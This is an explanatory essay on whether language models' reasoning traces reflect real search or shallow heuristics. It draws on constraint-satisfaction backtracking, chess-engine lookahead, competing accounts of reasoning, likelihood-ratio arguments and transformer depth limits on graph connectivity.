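# Do Language Models Search or Use Shallow Heuristics When They Reason, and How Could We Tell?

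## Search, heuristics and how language models produce reasoning

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, each based on the text before it. Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. On puzzles, proofs and planning problems, this passage often reads like a systematic search, in which the model lists options, tries one, reaches a contradiction and goes back. Researchers disagree about whether the written search or simpler cues in the problem determine the answer.

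Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave language models puzzles in which five entities, E1 to E5, each take a different one of five values, V1 to V5, and a list of facts rules out some of the pairings. While reasoning, a model may write "Suppose E4 = V2". The facts do not force that pairing, so it is a trial rather than a deduction. Say the model then derives a contradiction, drops V2, tries another value and ends with a valid assignment. The contradiction may have turned the model away from V2, in which case the exploration helped decide the answer. But the model could also produce the same text if it would have ended with that assignment whatever it wrote at that point, because some easily read feature of the puzzle, such as the order of the list, already favoured it.

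### Search on a small puzzle

Computer science has a precise notion of search that long predates language models. The puzzle above is a constraint satisfaction problem. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006) defines such a problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each, and constraints on which values can be combined. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. A state of the search is a partial solution, which gives values to only some of the variables. Searching means generating partial solutions, keeping track of which have been tried, and extending or abandoning them until one becomes a solution. A dead end is a partial solution that cannot be completed. Backtracking means abandoning a failed partial solution and resuming from an earlier choice.

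One of Hou and Tang's puzzles is small enough to work by hand. Its facts leave these candidates:

| Entity | Values still open |
|---|---|
| E1 | V1, V3 |
| E2 | V1, V5 |
| E3 | V2, V5 |
| E4 | V4 |
| E5 | V2, V3 |

Depth-first search extends one partial solution as far as it can, and when that fails, it returns to the most recent choice with untried options. If it fills the entities in name order and tries higher-numbered values first, it gives E1 the value V3 and E2 the value V5. E3 cannot also have V5, so it gets V2, and E4 gets V4. E5 can only take V2 or V3, and both are already used. There are no other values to try for E4 or E3, so the search returns to E2, replaces V5 with V1 and continues. E3 then gets V5, E4 gets V4 and E5 gets V2, which completes the assignment.

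The program made its mistake in this run at E2. No solution combines E1 = V3 with E2 = V5, but the failure showed only at E5. On larger problems the gap between a wrong choice and its first visible consequence can be very long, and most of the computation in a search happens in that gap.

The puzzle has a second solution, in which E1 to E5 take the values V1, V5, V2, V4 and V3, respectively. A depth-first search that tries lower-numbered values first finds it without backtracking. So the order in which a program tries options affects how much work it does and, when a problem has several valid answers, which one it finds.

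Breadth-first search extends all partial solutions of one length before it lengthens any of them further. Here it would hold two partial solutions after E1, three after E2, and four after both E3 and E4. At E5 two of the four fail, and the other two become the two solutions. The bookkeeping is nearly the same as in depth-first search, but a breadth-first program always takes the oldest path on its list, while a depth-first program takes the newest, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in *Uninformed Search Strategies*. Breadth-first search needs more memory. If every partial solution has *b* extensions, its list grows roughly as *b* to the power of the depth, while a backtracking program works on one partial solution at a time. A trace that runs "suppose this, contradiction, then try that" follows the depth-first pattern.

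### Variable order and value order

Depth-first search does not specify which variable to fill next (the variable order) or which of its values to try first (the value order). The best-known rule for variable order is fewest-candidates-first, which picks the variable with the fewest options left. The solver literature calls this rule minimum remaining values, or MRV.

On the puzzle above, the rule starts with E4, which has only one candidate. The other four have two each, so the program breaks the tie by name, choosing E1 and giving it V3 as before. That leaves E5 with only V2, so E5 comes next, then E3 with V5, then E2 with V1. The program reaches the same solution as the first run without hitting the dead end. This is the dynamic form of the rule, which recounts the candidates after every assignment. The static form counts them once, before the search begins, so it would visit E4, E1, E2,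 E3 and E5 in that order and hit the same dead end as name order did.

The rule is usually attributed to Haralick and Elliott's *Increasing Tree Search Efficiency for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1980). Van Beek credits Golomb and Baumert's *Backtrack programming* (1965) with proposing it and the later paper with making it popular. Haralick and Elliott state the idea as a maxim: "To succeed, try first where you are most likely to fail." They assume that each candidate value works with probability *q*, independently of the others. A variable with *n* candidates then has no working value with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is largest when *n* is smallest. If *q* is one half, a variable with one candidate fails half the time and a variable with four fails one time in sixteen. Every variable must eventually get a value, so it is better to discover a failure before assigning more variables.

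Haralick and Elliott took this to mean that the rule works by keeping the branches of the search short. Van Beek recounts that Smith and Grant tested and refuted this explanation, and that Beck and colleagues could confirm the fail-first principle only by measuring the number of partial solutions visited instead of the depth. The rule's practical benefit is less in doubt. In the textbook section *Variable and value ordering*, Russell and Norvig say that it sometimes beats a random or fixed order by a factor of 1,000 or more, though the gain varies widely with the problem.

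The advice for choosing values is the opposite. Russell and Norvig recommend first trying the value that rules out the fewest options for neighbouring variables, because a program that needs only one solution should look where it is most likely to find one. Many simple solvers skip this step and try values in the order they are listed.

### Guiding search and replacing it

The fewest-candidates-first rule is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but guarantees nothing. Applying it takes very little computation. In the puzzle, a program can find E4, the entity with the most exclusion facts, by counting lines. Good search programs depend on such rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon explained why in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976): a search with *B* options at each step has *B* to the power *D* possibilities at depth *D*, and no real machine can go through them all. Chess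 programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred because they were selective about which moves to consider.

Evidence that a language model uses a heuristic is therefore not evidence against search. A heuristic can guide a search, in which the model explores alternatives and keeps track of them, or it can replace the search. Here, a *shallow heuristic* means one that replaces search. The model uses it to pick an answer or a next step from easily read features of the problem, without exploring consequences.

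In the puzzle, a fixed rule and a search are indistinguishable until the first wrong choice. One such rule goes down the list and gives each entity the lowest-numbered open value that no other entity holds, without revising earlier choices. It produces the correct answer, V1, V5, V2, V4, V3. Depth-first search that tries lower-numbered values first produces the same answer, with the same steps in the same order. If both procedures try the highest-numbered values first instead, the rule leaves no value for E5 and fails, while the search backtracks to E2 and recovers.

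A recent Sudoku solver shows a learned heuristic in the guiding role. In *DiBS* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues keep a conventional backtracking program with the fewest-candidates-first rule and add a neural network that only ranks the values. The program consults it when the chosen cell has exactly two candidates left, and it never discards the lower-ranked one, so it still finds a solution whenever one exists. Suppose that exactly one of the two candidates leads to the solution. Write *T*₁ for the expected cost of exploring the right branch, *T*₂ for that of exhausting the wrong one, and *p* for the probability that the program tries the right one first. The expected cost is then

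*T*₁ + (1 − *p*) *T*₂.

Better guidance raises *p* and saves the most computation where wrong branches take long to explore. As *p* approaches 1, the program stops entering wrong branches and its runs look increasingly like those of a rule that never searches, which makes search harder to detect from outside. Other Sudoku networks output the whole grid directly, with no solver to catch mistakes.

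Reasoning without search can be sound. Newell and Simon discussed the possibility of "substituting recognition for search": a chess master may know about 50,000 patterns, each tied to a suitable response. They also described a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off and asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the remaining black and white squares are unequal in number and no covering exists. This argument is not shallow, though it doesn't involve trying any placements. Solving puzzles can involve small deductions of this kind. When a model writes that E4 must have V4 because the facts exclude everything else, it has not tried out an assumption.

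### How a language model writes its reasoning

To run a language model, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that represent the text so far, called activations, recombines them and passes the result to the next layer. The network converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. One run through the stack is called a *forward pass*, and in an ordinary language model it yields one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

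Ordinary language models generate text from left to right and cannot erase it. (Masked diffusion models can instead fill blanks in any order.) When an ordinary model backtracks in its reasoning, the failed attempt stays in the text and the model writes a new one after it. A conventional solver restores an earlier state from memory, whereas a language model has to reconstruct that state from text that still contains the mistake.

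The number of layers is fixed, so one forward pass goes through the same number of successive steps on an easy puzzle as on a hard one. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make this the centre of their account of reasoning. They describe search on an input *x* as a chain of states,

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁),

which stops at the first state that passes a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. Each step *f* depends on the state before it, and so does the stopping point *k*. A single pass has no way to keep going until such a test succeeds. Writing gives the model one, since every token buys another pass and puts an intermediate result where later passes can read it. The limit applies to searches of unbounded length. A few steps of exploration, or several alternatives side by side, might still fit within the layers of one pass.

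Their definition is wider than the one used here. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers satisfies it, because each division depends on the last remainder and the method stops when the remainder is zero. But the method never has alternatives to choose between or a failed attempt to abandon. A long chain of dependent steps is not enough for search in the solver's sense, which also requires options and a record of which ones have failed.

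The text a model writes before its final answer is its *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought. At first, people mostly got these traces by asking for them in the prompt. Reasoning models are language models trained to produce long traces by default, typically through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes the text that preceded correct answers more likely. Because the reward usually depends on the final answer, training favours traces that help the model reach it, but does not directly require the written steps to be the ones that produced it.

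Search could thus take place in the written text or inside the network. In the text, "Suppose E4 = V2" is a state, the contradiction marks a dead end, and later passes can read both. Inside the network, the activations would have to represent alternatives such as E4 = V2 and E4 = V3, and something about where each leads, before the model has written either. Search in one place does not imply search in the other. A trace may display a search whose outcome the network had already fixed, and a short trace that tries no alternatives may follow an internal comparison of them. The network may also propose a promising candidate that the model then checks in the text. Hou and Tang use search procedures to predict which answer a model will give, and make no claim about the computation that produces it.

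Researchers often look inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations, such as the value E4 will have in the final answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

In an intervention, researchers change something during a run and check whether the output changes as a result. They can change the text, as Hou and Tang did when they cut a trace short and had the model continue from the cut many times. They can also change the network, as in activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another.

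## The competing accounts and what each predicts

Researchers who agree that a model solved a puzzle may still disagree about what determined its answer. The answer may depend on a search, either written out in the model's trace or carried out inside the network. Training may have compressed the results of many earlier searches into a fast rule for choosing. The trace may just help the model retrieve text of the right shape, or heuristics may propose a few options that the model briefly checks. A model could also work one way on familiar puzzles and another way on new ones.

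### Search in the trace

The case for written search starts from a gap in published solutions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) points out that textbooks print finished proofs without the failed attempts behind them. Its example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and contestants had to show that some starting line uses every point as a pivot infinitely often. The proof is a few sentences long and needs no advanced theory, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It starts by choosing a line that splits the points about evenly, and the reason for that choice becomes clear only after studying how the line moves. A model that had learned only from finished proofs would have to write this first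 step without studying the line's motion, whereas a long trace gives it room to do so first.

Xiang and colleagues also cite results on a set of competition mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat ordinary models. Its lead over most of them grew as the problems got harder. In their traces, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, return to earlier points and check intermediate results. Xiang and colleagues suggest that o1's training data contained examples of search and that its output resembles them, but they do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers a question. A model could learn from such examples to produce text that looks like backtracking without learning to use information from a failed branch.

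In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was asked whether outside software had helped. He replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans do not use a proof checker when they reason. He also rejects Apple's 2025 finding that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles. He attributes the collapse to a training quirk that he says is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models.

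An open problem has no published solution to copy, so the unit distance result is strong evidence against plain recall, but it does not show which written steps the answer depended on. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the trace, so outside researchers cannot change a step and see whether the proof changes.

### Search inside the network

A model might also compare options in its activations before writing any of them down. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) looks for this in the part of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, that proposes a move in a single forward pass. In some positions, the network's activations held information about the best move two turns later, and the proposed move depended on such activations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that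 the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

So training can produce internal lookahead that nobody programmed. But Leela's network learned only chess, and training may not have the same effect in language models. A language model's fixed number of layers would also limit how far an internal search could run before the model has to output a token.

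Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues more broadly that language models' multi-step reasoning happens mainly in the sequence of hidden states, and that the written trace captures only part of it. Wang cites findings that researchers can use activations to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning, and that they can improve reasoning by adjusting a few internal features. This thesis does not require search, because it would also hold if the model followed a single chain of internal deductions without considering alternatives.

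### Search compressed into a policy

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to a choice. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a policy can reproduce the results of search. They took the positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16, a top search-based engine, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to predict these values. To play, a program uses a network to score each legal move and picks the highest, without exploring any continuation.

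Their largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memory of particular positions cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. The compression was imperfect, however, since Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move solved 99.8% of the puzzles and scored about 400 rating points higher in a tournament between the programs. The result also doesn't rule out search inside the network. Jenner and colleagues found lookahead in Leela's network, which also picks its moves without an outside search.

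In language models, the compression would happen during reinforcement learning. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) starts from systems in which a model generates candidate solutions and a separate program tests them. Training the model on the tested solutions builds part of the test into the model, so an answer that took many attempts during training may later take one. The model may still write "suppose this, contradiction", but on this account the written attempts contribute little to the answer.

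### Retrieval with the help of the trace

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads that group at Arizona State University, favours another explanation. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A language model reconstructs a plausible continuation word by word from the patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. His group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such changes.

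Kambhampati extends the idea to reasoning models in the Quanta essay, though he does not consider the case closed. He doubts that a language model would describe a derivation step by step before giving the solution, because for a system trained as these are, that is harder than guessing the solution. He compares the trace to mumbling to jog one's memory: the words matter only in so far as they shake something useful loose. Kambhampati and colleagues put the idea as an inequality. If *T* is the problem and *A* is the text the model adds before answering, then

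P(correct answer given *T* and *A*) > P(correct answer given *T* alone).

The inequality can hold even when *A* makes no sense to a reader, but it also holds when *A* is a flawless search, so it does not by itself favour retrieval. Support for retrieval has to come from experiments in which meaningless or mismatched traces work as well as correct ones. The renaming result is also ambiguous. Familiar names may help a model understand the rules or choose which option to try first, and either way a model that searches would also do worse without them.

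Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts some of the same evidence without adopting the theory. She told Quanta Magazine that training models to write traces improves their accuracy, that the text need not reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. These observations are compatible with both compressed search and retrieval. Mitchell cares about the mechanism because she wants models to reach correct answers for correct reasons, especially where nobody can check the answers independently. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning, and this is easier to measure.

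### Heuristics with brief checks

In the mixed account, learned heuristics supply a few promising options and the model examines each one briefly before it commits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, give the clearest evidence for it. They had language models play four-in-a-row and extracted from each trace the moves and replies that the model had considered. They then compared two formulas for predicting the move it chose. One scored the positions at the ends of the explored lines and carried those scores back to the first move. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move. The second formula predicted the choices better for every model tested, although a formula that ignored the trace did worse than both. The candidates in the trace therefore helped predict the model's choice, but the deeper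 exploration seems to have added little.

Heuristics may also override a successful search, so that it does not decide the network's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in Leela's network, learned preferences for certain moves can override what the internal lookahead finds.

People seem to mix the two as well. In *Reasoning is not search*, a forum post, a chess player goes through a winning combination and notes how few lines they calculated. The player first worked out what a rook move had to prevent, which left three moves, and then found a flaw in one of them. A commenter objected that this does not rule out search, because a chess program with good enough rules for ordering its moves also explores very little. It can stop once it finds a move that is clearly sufficient. The player replied that the constraints people use are specific to the position and often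 new, unlike the fixed rules of such programs.

### Disagreements about the word "reasoning"

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as adaptive search. They distinguish it from memorisation and from comprehension, by which they mean using learned associations without a step-by-step procedure. On their view, the same question can fall into different categories depending on what the model has seen. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

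*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad et al., 2025) instead defines reasoning ability by performance. A model has it if its accuracy holds up on problems whose simplest solutions are more complex than any in its training data. A problem's length does not determine this complexity, since a long string of identical letters can be trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle may need many steps. The definition is testable, but it does not identify a mechanism, because a compressed policy that generalised far enough would pass. Applying the test also requires knowing what was in the training data, which the makers of leading models rarely disclose in full.

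Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would drop the word "reason" for what language models do. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that turns each context *x* into a probability distribution over the next token. On this account, what looks like logic is a statistical regularity in κ. He proposes measuring how stable that regularity is. If *t* changes the wording of a problem but not its logic, the two distributions κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) should differ by no more than a small amount ε.

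The measure is useful, but a Markov process can still carry out a search. A depth-first solver on a computer with finite memory is a Markov process, because its next state depends only on its present one. Describing a system this way does not determine which algorithm, if any, its transitions carry out.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It calls an exploration systematic only if every step is legal, it reaches a solution, and each state helps either to reach a solution or to rule out alternatives. A model that revisits old attempts fails this test, but if those attempts determined its answer, it would still be searching, though badly.

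### Signatures of each account

We can test the accounts where their predictions differ. The table below lists what a simple version of each predicts. "Lookahead" means how many steps ahead a solver must look to choose the next step correctly.

| Signature | Search in the trace | Search inside the network | Compressed search | Approximate retrieval | Heuristics with brief checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
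| Effort grows with dead ends | Yes, each one lengthens the trace | Not visibly; errors rise when the layers run out | No; hard cases bring errors instead | Only on familiar kinds of problem | Slightly, then levels off |
| Generalisation to greater lookahead | Yes, while the trace has room | Up to a limit set by the layers | Weakens beyond the training range | Poor without similar examples | Good only where the heuristic still ranks well |
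| Indifference to renaming and wording | High | High | High only for variations covered in training | Low | Partial; proposals shift more than checks |
| Answers move when search order changes | Yes, to the solution the new order reaches first | Yes, if the network adopts the order | Only if training covered such orders | Possibly, in no fixed direction | Often, because proposals change |
| Deep findings alter the first choice | Yes, once written | Yes, even if unwritten | No; the choice reflects past searches | Only through associated words | Rarely; shallow findings do |
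| Sensitivity to edited steps | High where the step matters | Low | Low | Depends on form more than logic | High for the checks, low elsewhere |
| Internal states that track candidates | Needed mainly for the current step | Yes, with their consequences | Scores for options, without consequences | Not needed | A short list with rough scores |

Several accounts predict that changing the search order can change the model's answer, so which answer it changes to separates them better than whether it changes. Hou and Tang therefore worked out in advance which valid solution each order should favour. Renaming a value from V2 to "lamp" should not affect a search program's answer, but reordering the values can properly lead it to a different valid answer if it takes them in the order listed.

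Discoveries made several steps into exploring an option are more informative than immediate ones. Suppose a model first prefers option A, explores it, and discovers several steps later that A fails. If the model is doing written search, it should abandon A, and removing the discovery from its written reasoning should restore its preference for A. If it follows a compressed policy, it should prefer A in both cases. If A fails at the next step, a brief check would also catch the failure, so such a puzzle cannot distinguish written search from the mixed account.

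Long and short traces are also hard to compare because a longer trace both changes the text and gives the model more forward passes, a difficulty Wang makes central. Wang therefore adds another hypothesis to the written and hidden ones, that the extra computation may produce most of the gain, whatever form it takes. To test whether the content of the trace matters, researchers need to change the steps while keeping computation the same. Wang also warns that the computation hypothesis explains nothing if its defenders can attribute every improvement to extra computation after the fact.

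### Why small problems leave the mechanism open

On a small enough set of problems, a list of rules can reproduce any search program exactly. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, each of five entities has a non-empty set of candidates from five values. That allows 31 sets per entity and at most 31⁵, or about 28.6 million, combinations, including those with no solution. A table with one row for each combination could return the same answers as depth-first search. If each row also stored the search program's steps, including dead ends, the table would produce an identical trace.

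This literal table is not feasible for larger puzzles. Ten entities and ten values give 1,023¹⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰, while the search program needs no new instructions. But a network does not need a separate rule for every puzzle. The chess policy of Ruoss and colleagues chose good moves in positions absent from its training data because what it had learned applied to many positions. Success on unseen puzzles therefore rules out a lookup table, but compressed search, retrieval and the mixture all remain possible.

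Small problems also hide unreliable search. Lu and colleagues imagine a solver exploring a tree in which every choice has two branches, *d* is the depth, and *m* of the end points are solutions. A systematic search always finds one. Their "wandering" solver sometimes overlooks a branch, and *q* is the probability that it does not do so at a given choice. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

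With *q* = 0.95 and five solutions, the formula gives one failure in about 4,500 puzzles at depth 5. The success rate falls to 91% at depth 20, 34% at depth 50 and 3% at depth 100. On a benchmark of shallow puzzles, this solver would score almost the same as a complete search.

Testing models on harder problems helps distinguish the accounts, but a collapse in accuracy does not identify the mechanism. The wandering solver explores alternatives and fails because small lapses accumulate. A policy that does no search could show a similar drop. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at which problems the model gets wrong. The wandering solver should fail more often as the number of choices grows, whereas a shallow heuristic should fail wherever its preferred option is wrong, even on a short problem.

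### How much a matching observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one account over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model matches a search program's answer with probability 0.95 if it searches, and 0.90 if it follows a cue that usually points to the same answer. The likelihood ratio for a match is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which barely favours search. Twenty independent matches give a ratio of only about 3, so someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would now think search about 75% likely. If one of the twenty answers were a mismatch, the ratio would fall to about 1.4, because mismatches are twice as likely under the cue (0.10 against 0.05).

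Now suppose the researcher picks discriminating cases, puzzles on which the cue and the search program point to different answers. A model following the cue matches the program with probability 0.10, so each match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 in favor of search. Two independent matches have a combined ratio of about 90, which raises the probability of search from the same starting point to about 99%.

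The multiplication is valid only if the cases are independent, and twenty relabelled copies of one puzzle may share whatever feature determines the answer. The ratio also applies only to the two explanations compared. Hou and Tang chose puzzles on which the fewest-candidates-first order and name order lead to different solutions, so a match can favour one order over the other. But each exclusion fact removes one candidate, so the entity with the fewest candidates is always the one that appears in the most facts. A model that started with the most-mentioned entity would visit the entities in the same order. The likelihood ratio between counting candidates and choosing the most-mentioned entity is therefore 1 on these puzzles, however many the model solves.

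## What transformers can compute and what small ones learn when trained to search

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions, and another step processes each position on its own. Because the number of layers is fixed, theorists can work out which problems a transformer could solve if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had the best possible values. Researchers separately study whether training finds such values, using small transformers for which they control all the training data.

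Both lines of work rely heavily on one problem, graph connectivity. A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges, and the problem is to decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues give an example in English. If Alice is a mammal, she has fur and is warm-blooded. If she has fur, she sheds, and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. Proving that Alice the mammal can shiver means finding a path from "mammal" to "can shiver". A solver that starts with "has fur" reaches a dead end at "sheds".

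### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in a single forward pass. A common conjecture is that graph connectivity is outside TC⁰. If so, every transformer that answers this way fails on some graphs once they are large enough.

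That leaves open how large "large enough" is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are sufficient for a graph of a given size, and found that the number grows only with the logarithm of the size. Their construction doubles the length of the known paths in each round. Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) be true if a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from node *i* to node *j*. At the start, *B*₀ is true for each edge and for each node paired with itself. Then

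*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are both true for some node *k*.

Take a chain of eight nodes, 1 → 2 → 3 → … → 8, and ask whether node 1 leads to node 8.

| Round | Longest distance covered | Nodes that node 1 is found to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 to 8 |

Following the chain edge by edge takes seven steps, but doubling takes three rounds, because every node extends its reach at the same time. By the end of round 2, node 1 is connected to node 5 and node 5 to node 8, so round 3 joins these two connections. A chain of 1,024 nodes takes ten rounds. The number of rounds depends on the length of the paths, so a graph with a million nodes needs just three if no connected pair is more than eight edges apart.

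Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two layers for each round and 18 for the rest of the work. A transformer with 32 layers, a common number for small open models, could therefore handle any graph of up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers could handle about 2.1 billion nodes. But the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space after a graph of *n* nodes, which is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for the larger graph. It also sometimes attends to later parts of the input, which ordinary language models cannot do.

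*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) cites Sanford and colleagues (2024) for the result that a logarithmic number of layers is necessary as well as sufficient for graph connectivity. Widening the layers is a poor substitute for adding more, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

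They also checked the logarithmic relationship by training networks on a simpler problem, tracking the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. Among networks with 6 to 24 layers, adding about 4.8 layers doubled the length of the series a network could track with at least 95% accuracy. This experiment supports the theory about depth but doesn't test search, because the task involves no choices.

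Path doubling is a kind of search because it generates partial paths, keeps track of them and extends them. It resembles breadth-first search run from every node at once. It involves no trial and error, since the network never selects one branch to follow or discards another, and wrong branches never connect to the goal. Inspecting the network would therefore reveal no option that it was "currently trying", even though the search determines the answer.

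### What written steps add

A written trace gives the network more forward passes, but a short trace adds little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that a transformer gains barely any power when the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, but that a number proportional to the length itself helps with problems that have to be solved in sequence. Their 2025 paper includes the more precise result that transformers with logarithmically many steps remain in TC⁰.

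A counting argument makes this plausible. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of *v*, a trace of log₂ *n* tokens can take only

*v*^(log₂ *n*) = *n*^(log₂ *v*)

different forms. That number is polynomial in *n*, so a wide, shallow circuit could check all possible traces side by side. If the conjecture about connectivity holds, the written steps must therefore grow faster than the logarithm of the graph's size, while a logarithmic number of layers is enough. A layer updates every position at once, whereas a written step adds a single token.

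With a long enough trace, on the other hand, a tiny network can carry out a complete depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, built one with two layers. Its prompt lists the edges of a graph, the target and the starting node, and the model then writes down each node as it visits it. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the end of an edge also carries its beginning, and each visited node also carries the one visited before it. The second layer contains two attention heads, units that each compute their own pattern of attention:

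- The forward head gives a high score to every node that an edge connects to the current one, and cancels the score of any node already in the trace.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first arrived.

The model writes the node with the highest total score, so it moves to an unvisited neighbour if one remains and otherwise backtracks. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a single layer would have to be far wider. The information it has to deliver to one position grows as *N*² on dense graphs with *N* nodes, compared with *N* log *N* for their two layers.

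In this network, the written search fully determines the outcome. The trace is the network's only record of what it has tried, so if someone deleted a visited node from the text, the forward head would treat that node as unvisited. The network would therefore be sensitive to edited steps, as we would expect if it searches in the trace.

Additional layers can combine the written search with an internal one. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check, before each written move, whether some neighbour leads to the target within a horizon of

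*L* = 1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps, counted from the current node. The horizon is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. If the target is that close, the model heads for it, and otherwise it continues its ordinary depth-first search. The more layers such a model has, the fewer dead ends it may write, so a trace without backtracking could reflect more internal search rather than none.

Connectivity is an easy search problem because conventional programs solve it in time that grows modestly with the size of the graph. Sudoku extended to grids of any size is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case. There is no guarantee that a transformer with a logarithmic number of layers or a trace of polynomial length can solve it. Where such guarantees do exist, they show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

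### Learning to search a graph in one pass

To test what small transformers learn from training, Saparov and colleagues gave them a directed graph with no cycles, a start node and a goal node, and trained them to output the next node on a path to the goal. The models had to answer in one forward pass, without writing intermediate steps.

They measured the difficulty of each problem by its lookahead. If *P* is the path from the start to the goal and *S*₁, *S*₂, … are the other paths that leave the start, then the lookahead is

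*L* = min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|).

A solver can identify the correct first step by following the right branch until it reaches the goal, or by following every wrong branch to its end. The lookahead is the shorter of these two distances. In the example about Alice, it is 2 because both branches have two steps.

The researchers compared three sources of training graphs. The "naive" source joins nodes at random. Most of its problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur. In the "star" source, several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The "balanced" source produces every lookahead equally often and adds extra nodes and edges to remove simple cues, such as the start being the only node that no edge points to.

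The networks had six layers with one attention head each and were trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy on problems with a lookahead of 5, even though its training included such problems. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds. All three networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training problems.

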